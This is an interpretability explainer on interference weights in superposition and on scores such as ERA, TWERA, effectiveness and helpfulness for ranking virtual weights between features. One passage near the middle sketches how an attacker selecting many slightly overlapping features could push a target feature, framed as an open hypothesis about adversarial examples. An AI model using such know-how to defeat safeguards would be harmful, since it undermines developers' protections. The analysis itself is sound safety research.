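Dividing the bound by the number of pairs, with the same figures, shows that the average squared overlap can be at most about 0.04% lower than for random vectors. Training can therefore affect which features overlap, but it can barely reduce the total overlap. The bound is only a guide for virtual weights, because it applies to one set of vectors compared with itself, while a virtual weight compares a decoder vector with an encoder vector.

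Which features overlap matters a great deal, and real features are not arranged randomly. Features that are seldom active together can point in opposite directions with little harm, as Shi and colleagues explain, while features that are often active together may need to be well separated, or may point in similar directions and help to reconstruct each other. Even unrelated features are not arranged randomly in trained toy models. When Olah and colleagues trained such models to convergence with each feature active a quarter of the time, the features formed pentagons, so the interference weights clustered around a few values. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, the features formed no clean geometry, but no interference weight rose above a certain ceiling. The largest overlap between random vectors, by contrast, keeps growing with N. The random estimate shows that large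 weights can arise without any purpose, but we shouldn't use it to predict the weights in a particular model.

### Large weights between features that are never active together

In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues took a feature that promotes the names of games and plotted its largest positive and negative virtual weights. Many of the features these weights connected it to had no clear relation to games or were hard to interpret. A few made sense, including a second "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, and these stayed near the top when the researchers reweighted the list by how often the features are active together.

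A single feature might be unrepresentative, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 features. They drew equal numbers from each layer, choosing among features that are active on addition prompts and appear in the pruned attribution graphs. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then checked whether the two features each weight connects were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the dictionary's training data. They counted a weight as unused if its two features were never active together.

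Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. In many of the smallest size groups, fewer than one in ten feature pairs were ever active together. More importantly, a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile (the largest one in a million) were also unused.

How much this shows depends on how often we would expect two features to meet. With about 88 of the dictionary's 10 million features active on each token, an average feature would be active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens, and two average features with nothing to do with each other would be expected to meet 0.01 times. So for an unrelated pair, never meeting is normal, and it tells us almost nothing about a small weight. A large positive weight is different, because it pushes the target up every time the source is active. If the source is active 1,300 times and the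 target never joins it, the connection probably matters on fewer than one in 400 of the source's activations. On all the others, either the push doesn't reach the target's threshold or other inputs cancel it. (Features vary widely in how often they are active, so these are only orders of magnitude.)

Ameisen and colleagues say that the finding is not conclusive. Their sample may have missed the very tokens on which a connection matters, and a rare feature could be active too few times for its absence to mean much. They call the result suggestive of interference. Turner and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, are blunter and write that it labeled these weights as interference "without further evidence". (They also attribute the result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original describes it as a result about the 18-layer model.)

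A large negative weight can appear unused because it works. If the source feature suppresses its target strongly enough, the two are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and things suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. A count of joint activations could mark such a weight as unused even though it keeps the model from refusing a question it can answer. The count therefore can't show whether the large unused negative weights in the sample of 1,000 features are interference, working inhibition or a mixture of the two, so the evidence for interference rests mainly on the positive weights.

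### Toy models in which the right answer is known

In a language model nobody knows which connections ought to exist. Olah and colleagues therefore went back to the 2022 toy model of superposition and read it as a tiny circuit in which each feature should connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0. The model's matrix W maps the features into the narrow space and its transpose maps them back, so the virtual weights are the entries of

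$$U = W^{\top}W$$

The experiment had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2% of inputs. The ideal U is the identity matrix, with 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. The model can't produce it, because a product that passes through 20 dimensions has rank at most 20 and the identity has rank 100. The squared differences between U and the identity must add up to at least 80, according to a bound from Shi and colleagues. The experiment shows how this error is distributed.

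For every entry of U, they measured how much the loss changed when they set that entry to zero. A histogram of the weights, colored by this measurement, showed necessary weights alongside a mass of unnecessary ones. It resembled a plot from an actual language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for which Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and plotted the weights from a feature for Hebrew text to every output token. In that plot, too, tokens related to the feature stood out from a broad mass of unrelated ones.

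Next, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model that differed only in its random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but an interference weight's value in one model didn't predict its value in the other. This fits the idea that interference depends on where each training run happened to place the features. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two models, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

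Filtering a language model this way would require the same features in both runs. Input and output tokens are the same in every run, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's retrained dictionaries shared only a minority of their features. Training a second language model is also expensive.

The first toy model is too easy in one respect, because all of its real weights ought to be 1 and they stand well apart from the rest. In the one-layer transformer, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) had real weights and apparent interference weights of the same size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave the toy model a more complicated circuit to imitate:

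$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here A holds the target weights and v is −0.1 for every feature. The model had 128 features and 16 dimensions, with separate matrices for compressing the features and reading them out. The features were divided into eight blocks of 16, with connections only within a block. About one in ten of the possible connections in a block had a weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Roughly 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were therefore real, and many of those were weak. Each feature was active on 30% of inputs, so an average input had 38 active features sharing 16 dimensions.

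The real and interference weights in this model overlap strongly in size, so a high cut-off loses many real connections and a low one lets in a lot of interference. Shi and colleagues also conclude that no threshold on size separates the two kinds. The 400-source example above fails for a similar reason, since its many weak connections compete with a very large number of random overlaps.

This result is weaker evidence about language models than the first toy model might suggest, because Olah and colleagues chose the settings to produce it. They found it tricky to get both an overlap in size and an informative comparison of seeds. With some settings, both seeds led to the same arrangement of features, so even the interference matched. With others, the two models represented such different sets of weights that the real weights did not match. Dividing the features into blocks helped with the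 first problem. They found no setting that kept all the properties they wanted when they trained to convergence, so the overlap they report comes from models that were still improving. The experiment shows that weight superposition can produce the pattern in the base64 feature, but other causes might produce it too.

A further toy model comes closer to explaining why large weights are often inactive. It had two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some between-set weights were very large and negative. A negative weight onto a feature that should be off does no harm because the ReLU turns the result into zero, but a positive weight may switch the feature on by mistake, and training discourages this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats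 positive overlaps between features as the harmful ones.

This model accounts well for large negative weights between features that are never active together, but less well for the large positive ones in the 18-layer model. A language model has other ways to keep the target feature inactive, such as higher thresholds and negative inputs from other features, and these might stop a large positive weight from activating it. Nobody has shown that this happens in the 18-layer model.

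### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, which is roughly the weight the connection would have if the model could train every feature-to-feature connection separately instead of squeezing them all through a narrow stream. Interference is the difference:

$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij}$$

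The second definition asks what happens to the loss L when we remove the weight:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{model with } U_{ij}=0) - L(\text{model})$$

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls. In practice, the cut-off for a real weight in the toy model was a rise of more than 0.0001.

A single weight can be partly real and partly interference under the first definition, but it must be entirely one or the other under the second. Some invented examples show how much the two definitions can differ.

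| Case | Ideal weight | Observed weight | First definition | Second definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful connection that superposition has weakened | 0.8 | 0.5 | interference of −0.3 | real |
| Useful connection that the model left out | 0.3 | 0 | interference of −0.3 | no weight to remove |
| Accidental overlap that raises the loss | 0 | 0.4 | interference of 0.4 | interference |
| Accidental overlap that cancels another one | 0 | −0.4 | interference of −0.4 | real |

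Both definitions give odd results. In the second row, the first definition assigns interference to a connection that doesn't exist. The last row shows a problem with the second definition. Suppose two accidental weights of 0.4 and −0.4 always act together and cancel. Removing either one leaves the other uncancelled and may raise the loss, so a test that removes one weight at a time can count both as real, even though removing both would change nothing.

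Turner and colleagues chose the second definition for their one-layer transformer because it let them classify the model's actual weights without first working out ideal ones. Using it, they showed that the large weight from the token "IN" to the output "utions" is harmful. This definition also suits anyone asking which connections matter to the model as it is. The first definition fits better with the original idea of a larger, cleaner circuit that the model can only approximate.

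Both take a great deal of computation. The first requires storing the full table of virtual weights, already tens of trillions for 10 million features, and then training it on a large amount of data. The second needs much less memory but requires a separate test of the loss for each entry. Olah and colleagues worry that dictionaries will eventually need billions of features, which would multiply the number of entries by at least ten thousand. They suggest brute force for small models and less computationally demanding substitutes for large ones, possibly checked against the exact measurement on a few weights.

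### Whether interference weights can be ignored

The case for ignoring interference weights is that the model gains nothing from them. They raise the loss or leave it unchanged. If researchers could write out all the virtual weights of a model as separate parameters and continue training, Olah and colleagues expect that the interference weights would go away. They add several qualifications:

- Features are often not perfectly monosemantic (limited to one meaning), so the loss may slightly favor keeping some interference, and one would need a small penalty to remove it.
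- Training could change the features themselves and use the extra room to put more of them in superposition.
- The model might learn connections that it had never represented before, or strengthen ones that superposition had weakened.

They think it would be safer to keep the virtual weights as they are and learn which ones to switch off. Their need for this procedure shows that "the weights would disappear with more training" is a useful intuition but not a workable test.

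Interference weights are still part of the model. Turner and colleagues stress that virtual weights reflect something real in the forward pass, even when they mislead someone trying to read a circuit from them. A weight that never acts on ordinary text may act on unusual text. Some researchers suspect that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

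The random-vector estimate shows how this could work for 88 active features with decoder vectors of length 1 and a target with an encoder vector of length 1. If the features are unrelated to the target, their overlaps mostly cancel and add up to something like 0.15. If an attacker could instead activate the 88 features out of 10 million that overlap most with the target, the overlaps would add up to about 6. A single perfectly aligned feature would add only 1. No individual overlap in the attack exceeds 0.1, and ordinary text would almost never produce this combination. The calculation doesn't show whether an attacker could find text that does.

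Shi and colleagues give an even simpler case, with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative values and the network recovers the feature exactly, so the overlaps seem harmless. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no features at all. If the training data never contained all three together, measuring the loss would not reveal the problem.

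The link to adversarial examples is still a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues list adversarial vulnerability among the things superposition might explain. The title of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* presupposes that more robust networks have less superposition, which is consistent with this. But a general relation between robustness and superposition doesn't show that particular interference weights cause particular failures.

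Whether interference weights can be ignored therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know. They are mostly clutter in a description of what the model has learned to do on ordinary text. But a claim that no input can make the model behave in a certain way has to account for them, because it must hold even for rare combinations of features. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that work on alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and behavior are what its developers intend, can set these weights aside, or at least that they matter much less there than real ones. They add that this view needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced of it. Alignment research also has to consider unusual inputs, including ones that people design to defeat a model's safeguards, so it may be hard to separate describing ordinary behavior from ruling out behavior on any input.

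Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting and to have low confidence in all of its claims. They nevertheless suggest that the ability to analyze a model's circuits globally may depend on whether interference can be ignored.

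## Weighting virtual weights by how often features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to keep interference out of a list of virtual weights. One is to study only the features that are active on a narrow set of prompts, such as two-digit additions. The other is to keep every feature but multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on ordinary text. If they are never active on the same token, the connection scores zero, however large its weight.

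### Expected residual attribution

Write i for the source feature, j for the target, $a_i$ and $a_j$ for their activations on the same token, and E for the average over all tokens in a dataset. The simpler of the two scores is expected residual attribution, or ERA:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 on all others. The bracket is therefore the source's average activation over the whole dataset, with the source counted as zero wherever the target is inactive. Multiplying by the virtual weight gives the source's average contribution to the target's pre-activation, with the same tokens counted as zero.

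ERA is the average, over all tokens in a dataset, of the residual-direct part of the attribution-graph edge between two features on the same token. This part excludes anything that passes through attention. When both features are active, it equals $a_i V_{ij}$, ignoring the normalization divisor. When the target is inactive, there is no edge, because the graph contains only active features, and the token counts as zero in the average. ERA can be computed without building the graphs, because $V_{ij}$ is constant and can be taken outside the average.

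Ameisen and colleagues credit the measure to Dunefsky and colleagues, whose formula for a single token gives the quantity that ERA averages. Because ERA is an average, it does not show how important a connection is on a single input, but that importance can be calculated by multiplying the virtual weight by the source feature's activation on that input.

### Giving more weight to strong activations

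Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, replaces the yes-or-no indicator with the target's activation:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is again an average of the source's activation, but each token is weighted by the target's activation. A token where the target's activation is 10 counts twenty times as much as one where it is 0.5. If the target had the same activation every time it was active, TWERA would equal ERA divided by the share of tokens on which the target is active, so the two scores would rank the target's sources in the same order.

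Small activations are often polysemantic, which is the reason for the change. A feature that responds strongly to one concept may respond weakly to unrelated text, and the sources that cause those weak activations are poor evidence of its main role.

Discounting weak activations has a drawback, because a model may rely on them. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under the athlete's name. One of them is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A TWERA ranking of this feature's sources therefore gives less weight to an occurrence of his name than to an occurrence of "synergy", even though the answer "basketball" depends on his name.

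Neither score depends on the source's scale, because rescaling a source leaves $a_i V_{ij}$ unchanged. Like attribution edges, both scores still depend on the target's scale, so we must fix a norm for the target features before comparing the targets of one source.

The ranking of a source's targets also depends on which score we use. ERA averages over all tokens, so a target that is active twice as often gets about twice the score from edges of the same size. TWERA removes this advantage by dividing by the target's average activation. A rare target can then rank above a common one if the source is nearly always active when the rare target is.

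### Collecting the statistics in one pass

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a procedure for computing related scores, and it also works for ERA and TWERA. The model runs forward over the corpus once, with no backward passes. For each pair of features, a program keeps a running sum of activations and multiplies it by the virtual weight only at the end. For ERA, the program sums $a_i$ over tokens where the target is active. For TWERA, it sums $a_i a_j$ and also keeps one total of $a_j$ per target. Several machines can process different batches of text and add up their sums afterwards. Turner and colleagues processed about 537 million tokens this way.

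Sparsity makes it much easier to track how often features are active together, because a token only affects pairs in which both features are active. The 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. If the active features are spread evenly over the layers, each token affects about 3,600 of roughly 47 trillion pairs.

The result also depends on the amount of text. Ameisen and colleagues used a sample of 150 million tokens to look for unused weights. By the same arithmetic, pairs of features would be active together about 540 billion times in a sample of that size. Even if each of those times involved a different pair, nearly 99% of all pairs would score exactly zero, whatever their weights. A zero means that the two features weren't active together in this much text, and a larger sample would turn some of the zeros into small scores.

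### Five sources and one target

Suppose we have 10,000 tokens, and the target is active on 100 of them. Its activation is 10 on 20 tokens (the strong tokens) and 0.5 on the other 80 (the weak tokens). Five sources have virtual weights to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation where the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | never active with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 on the 20 strong tokens | 0.0024 | 1.0 |
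| C | 0.3 | 4 on the 80 weak tokens | 0.0096 | 0.2 |
| D | −2 | never active with the target | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 50 on all 100 tokens | 0.005 | 0.5 |

For source B, the activations that count toward ERA add up to 20 × 4 = 80. Dividing by 10,000 tokens gives 0.008, and multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives 0.0024.

For TWERA, the target's activations add up to 20 × 10 + 80 × 0.5 = 240. The products of B's activation and the target's add up to 20 × 10 × 4 = 800. Dividing 800 by 240 gives 3.33, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.0.

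Sources B and C have the same weight and the same activation, but ERA is four times as large for C as for B because there are four times as many weak tokens as strong ones. TWERA is five times as large for B as for C because the strong tokens account for 200 of the target's total activation of 240. B better explains why the target reaches 10.

TWERA values are also easier to interpret because they have the same scale as a typical edge. Source E adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the target on every token where the target is active, so its TWERA is 0.5. Its ERA is a hundred times smaller only because the target is active on one token in a hundred.

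Ranking by the size of the raw weight would put D and A at the top, but both scores move them to the bottom. That is probably right for A, since a positive weight of 0.9 looks like interference if the target is never active when the source is, but it may be badly wrong for D.

### Small weights from very active sources

Source E's weight is thirty times smaller than B's or C's, but E ranks above B by ERA and above C by TWERA. These rankings aren't necessarily wrong, because E does contribute 0.5, and its weight may be small only because of how the source is scaled.

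A source that is active almost everywhere can also score high, because neither formula uses the tokens where the target is off. If E were at 50 on all 10,000 tokens, both its scores would stay the same. But it would act as a constant bias, so it couldn't explain why the target is active on these 100 tokens and not on the other 9,900.

Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of the feature for saying the name of a game. When they sorted these connections by TWERA instead of by raw weight, many more were interpretable and many unrelated concepts dropped out. But many connections with strong TWERA values had virtual weights close to zero, though not exactly zero, since that would make the TWERA value zero too. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation statistics and changes which connections look important, in addition to removing large interference weights.

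They also took the more readable list as a sign that the virtual weights had contained useful signal all along. I would expect some improvement even if the weights contributed very little, because features that are often active on the same tokens tend to be about the same subject, whether or not one helps activate the other.

A ranking by co-activation alone, or one with the weights shuffled between pairs, would show how much the weights add, which the comparison with raw weights can't. The second game-name feature and the ultimate frisbee feature rank high in both lists, which suggests that the weights add something, but two connections are weak evidence.

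A more cautious option is to use the score only to drop connections below a cutoff, then rank the rest by virtual weight. Turner and colleagues use their own scores for both sorting and filtering. In the example, filtering would remove A and D and leave B and C tied ahead of E. The ranking would again depend on how the features are scaled, so one has to fix a norm first.

### Suppression gets no credit

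Both scores are zero for source D, whether it is unrelated to the target or switches the target off every time. In the second case, it could be the most important source in the table.

Suppose D fails to suppress its target once, and has an activation of 1 on one of the weak tokens. Its TWERA is then −2 × 0.5 × 1 / 240, or about −0.004. The score is nonzero only because the suppression failed, so a source that suppressed its target less reliably would look more important.

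Attribution graphs have a similar problem because they leave out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues partly got around this by comparing pairs of prompts. To study the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to say it can't answer, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and considered features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. They warn that moving from single-prompt graphs to global weights doesn't avoid the problem.

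A filter based on co-activation could lose important negative weights, as the line-break feature in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model shows. Attention supplies similar amounts of input to this feature on line breaks and on other whitespace tokens, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, so it needs much more input from attention to become active on them. These negative weights are a large part of why the feature responds to line breaks and not to other whitespace, but they mostly affect the feature on tokens where it stays off.

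Turner and colleagues address this by asking what the target's activation would have been without the connection. If $h_j$ is the target's pre-activation, the effect of the weight on one token is

$$\Delta a_j = a_j - \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(h_j - a_i V_{ij}\big)$$

Suppose D has an activation of 3 and so contributes −6, and the target's pre-activation is −1. The target is off, so this case adds nothing to ERA. Without D, the pre-activation would be 5. If the target's cutoff is below 5, the target would then be active at 5, so D's effect is −5.

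The same formula corrects an error in the other direction. If a source contributes 3 to a target whose activation is 1, ERA counts the full 3. But removing the source can lower the activation only from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1.

This takes more computation because the effect no longer splits into a fixed weight and an activation statistic. A program has to evaluate it token by token for every active source and every later target, including inactive targets. In the 18-layer model's dictionary, that is over 100,000 times as many pairs as ERA requires. Turner and colleagues could do this because their transcoder has only 4,096 features.

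### Connections through attention

ERA and TWERA cover only the residual-direct route, so they omit connections between different tokens, such as the one from "Digital" to "DAG" in the acronym example.

The scores can also be misleading for features on the same token. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a head cancels the residual-direct contribution, so the edge is 0, but ERA still includes a contribution of 4.

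The average could, in principle, include attention. For each head, we could sum the source's activations on the current and earlier tokens, weighted by attention, and multiply the sum by the head's fixed weight between the two features. Turner and colleagues do something like this with tokens as sources, using a head's total attention to a token in place of an activation. A deep model would need a separate table for every head. Ameisen and colleagues add that these tables would be of limited use without an explanation of why each head attends where it does, and that they would miss signals that pass through several heads in a row.

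### Dependence on the dataset

Suppose a second corpus of 10,000 tokens contains the same 20 strong tokens but none of the weak ones. The model and its weights are unchanged. Source C now scores zero on both measures, and B's TWERA rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The ERA ranking changes from C, E, B to B, E, C.

A single token on which both features are active can also change TWERA noticeably, especially when the target is rare. If source A were active at 4 on just one of the strong tokens in the original corpus, its TWERA would rise from 0 to 0.15, close to the 0.2 of source C, which is active with the target on 80 tokens.

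This dependence is the main objection to TWERA in *Circuit Insights*. The paper argues that the scores often diverge substantially from the transcoder's weights, which makes them sensitive to the evaluation data and limits their reliability as a weight-based method. (It also places the analysis by Ameisen and colleagues in Gemma-2-2B, but their TWERA example comes from the 18-layer research model.)

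The objection is correct that TWERA doesn't describe the weights alone. But TWERA can only correct the raw weights by differing from them, so a difference isn't a fault in itself. Any score meant to find the connections that matter on ordinary text must also depend somewhat on data. Even the direct test, removing a weight and measuring the loss, has results that vary with the text. It seems more reasonable to ask researchers to name their corpus and check whether the ranking stays similar on another one.

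*Circuit Insights* offers an alternative, WeightLens, which describes features by the tokens that activate them. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if its weight is a statistical outlier. For connections between features, the cutoff is three standard deviations above the mean. That isn't very strict for a dictionary with about 16,000 features per layer, such as Gemma-2-2B's. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in every earlier layer would pass by chance.

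WeightLens therefore checks the candidate tokens it collects from the outliers by running each one through the model, and keeps only those that activate the feature. For example, one Gemma-2-2B feature responds to forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of them activates the feature, so WeightLens removes them. The description has to come from an earlier feature instead, which also responds to "all" and has an exceptionally strong weight to this one.

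The check can also reject connections that may be real. Another feature responds to plotting code that uses the Python library matplotlib, and one of its strongest sources is a feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". These words don't activate the matplotlib feature on their own, so WeightLens discards the connection. A co-activation score would keep it if the two features were active on the same tokens in a corpus of code.

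WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It needs no corpus, but it still has to run the model, and it provides little information about features that depend on context, for which data on joint activity would be most useful.

### Testing the scores where the answer is known

In a toy model, researchers can check a ranking against the measured effect of every weight. Olah and colleagues used this to compare four inexpensive ways of finding real weights:

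- the size of the raw weight
- expected attribution, which favors weights with large average effects
- target-weighted attribution, which favors weights with large effects on strongly active targets
- frequency, which favors weights that often have some effect

They used the same loss test as before to decide which weights were real. They also ranked the weights by the measured change in loss, which separates real weights from the rest perfectly by construction and so serves only as an upper bound for the comparison.

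They first plotted precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights that are selected. A stricter cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Recall treats all real weights as equally important, which Olah and colleagues thought was the wrong goal. If a model had 200 real weights and 20 of them accounted for 90% of the total benefit, a method that found only those 20 would have a recall of 10%. A method that found 100 of the other 180 would have a recall of 50% but capture only about 6% of the benefit, assuming those 180 contributed equally.

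They therefore replaced recall with loss gain, the sum of the individual changes in loss for the selected weights. Selecting a harmful weight lowers this sum, and more harmful weights lower it more. They called the result much more promising, but did not conclude that any of the four methods was best. Because loss gain still tests weights one at a time, it can count accidental weights as useful when they merely cancel each other.

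Co-activation weighting may also work better in the toy models than it would in a language model. In the simplest toy model, each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, and should activate only its own copy in the output. If that copy is active only when it should be, a real source is active whenever its target is, while an unrelated source is active on only 2% of those inputs. The co-activation statistic therefore favors the real connection by a factor of about 50. In the denser toy model, where features are active on 30% of inputs, the factor would be roughly three for a target with a single source.

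Olah and colleagues expect features in real language models to be correlated. Two features about chess may often be active together because they respond to the same text, even if neither usefully affects the other. An accidental weight between them would get a high score. The main toy models contain no such pairs, so success on them wouldn't show that the scores can distinguish a working connection from shared subject matter.

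Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as approximations to a weight's effect on the model's output, assuming that large effects inside the model carry through to the output. In a trained transformer, they compared a version of expected attribution with their own measure of that effect on roughly 27,000 sampled points and found the two quite similar. But the version they tested already included the correction for suppression, along with other changes for attention scores and output probabilities, so the agreement is weaker support for the original formula, particularly for negative weights. They still recommend developing scalable approximations like ERA and TWERA, because their own measures take too much compute to use on most of the connections in a frontier model.

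## Scoring weights by their effect on the output and on the loss

A source feature can contribute strongly to a target feature's pre-activation on thousands of tokens without changing the model's predictions. ERA and TWERA would still rank it highly, because they measure only its effect on the pre-activation. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson estimated how much every virtual weight shifts the model's predictions. For samples of weights, they also measured whether the shift makes the predictions better or worse.

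They could do this because their one-layer transformer is tiny, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a context length of 1,024 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and stopped while the loss was still falling. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). This is equivalent to guessing among about 29 equally likely tokens. A uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 8.32 nats.

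Each input is a token plus a position, so there are 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 possible sources. There are also 4,096 transcoder features and 4,096 outputs. These numbers determine the sizes of the six families of virtual weights:

| Family | Size | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Tokens to logits through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
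| Tokens to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Tokens to features through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens to attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original because Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's reconstruction error back to the logits on every token. They attribute none of this error to virtual weights, so the scores cover only the part of the MLP that the transcoder reproduces.

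One of the model's predictions shows why the raw weights are confusing. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three routes contribute to this prediction: the direct route from the current token and its position, the route through attention and the route through the MLP. The direct route gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score. The largest single weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which looks wrong after "IN". This could be a rule the model learned from odd text or an accident.

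### Effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output distribution. Write $a_k$ for what the weight adds to the logit of output token k on one input, and $p_k$ for the model's probability of that token. Removing the weight multiplies each probability by $e^{-a_k}$, after which the probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to one. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

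$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-a}\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$$

The averages here are over the output tokens, weighted by probability. The approximation keeps only the second-order term and is accurate when a is small. A variance makes sense here because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Effectiveness is this quantity averaged over the data.

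For a weight w into a single logit, all but one of the $a_k$ are zero. The remaining one is sw, where s is the source's activation. For a token s is 1 when the token is present, and for a route through a head it is the head's total attention to the token. A quantity that equals sw with probability p and is otherwise zero has variance $s^2w^2p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

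A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if the target token is very improbable whenever the source is active. The large weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect for the second reason. Other routes lower the logit of "utions" so much that this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

Size alone is a poor guide to what a virtual weight does, and Costa and Tolooshams (2026) make a similar point about the overlap between sparse autoencoder features in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. To measure how much two features disturb each other, they define an "effective interference" that combines the features' overlap with statistics of how they are used. In their experiments, autoencoders with more constrained architectures reduced overlap mainly among features that are active together.

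Suppose s is 1, w is 2 and the model gives the target token a probability of 0.01. The formula gives ½ · 4 · 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0198 nats, but the exact KL divergence is 0.0113, so the formula overestimates the effect of a strong push upward. If w is −2, the estimate is still 0.0198 but the exact value is 0.0419, so the formula underestimates the effect of strong suppression. The error shrinks quickly as the magnitude of the weight decreases, and for w = 0.2 it is only about 7%.

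These errors matter less when the aim is to rank components. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an independent test of the same second-order estimate in Pythia-410M, which switched off one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time, in 303 cases, and compared the estimate with the measured KL divergence. The rank correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. This is good evidence that the approximation puts effects in the right order, although the experiment removed whole features rather than single weights, and a rank correlation would not reveal an estimate that is consistently too high.

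### Helpfulness

Effectiveness is unsigned. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one weight is removed, the same test that Olah and colleagues applied to their toy models. Helpfulness has an exact formula for weights into logits.

The loss on one token is $\log Z - z_t$, where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct next token and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Taking sw away from one logit multiplies Z by $1 - p(1-e^{-sw})$. If that logit belongs to the correct token, $z_t$ also falls by sw, which raises the loss by sw. Averaging over the data gives

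$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(\text{target token is correct})\Big]$$

In the example with s = 1, w = 2 and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about −0.0087. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss by 0.0087 nats when some other token is correct, and raises it by 2 − 0.0087 = 1.9913 nats when the target is correct. These effects cancel on average if the target is correct 0.0087/2 of the time, or about 0.43%. The weight is helpful above that rate and harmful below it, but its effectiveness is the same in both cases.

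The model gives the token a probability of 1%, and without the weight it would give about 0.14%. The token is correct 0.3% of the time, so some increase is justified, but the weight raises the probability so much that it increases the loss. A harmful weight can therefore have the right sign but be too large.

No such balance exists for "utions". Turner and colleagues found that the token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so the weight makes the loss worse whenever it changes the output. To their knowledge, nobody had previously demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. The demonstration doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight connects one token to another and involves no learned feature.

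The formula also counts any negative weight to a token that never follows the source as helpful, even if the weight is as accidental as the one to "utions". Most pairs of tokens in a vocabulary of 4,096 rarely or never occur in sequence, so about half of purely random weights between them would count as helpful.

Both scores also depend on what counts as a weight of zero. Adding 1 to every weight from "IN" to the 4,096 outputs would leave every prediction unchanged. But a weight of −1 would become 0, and removing it would then have no effect. One way to set the zero point is to subtract the mean unembedding vector, as Hanna and Ameisen do for attribution graphs.

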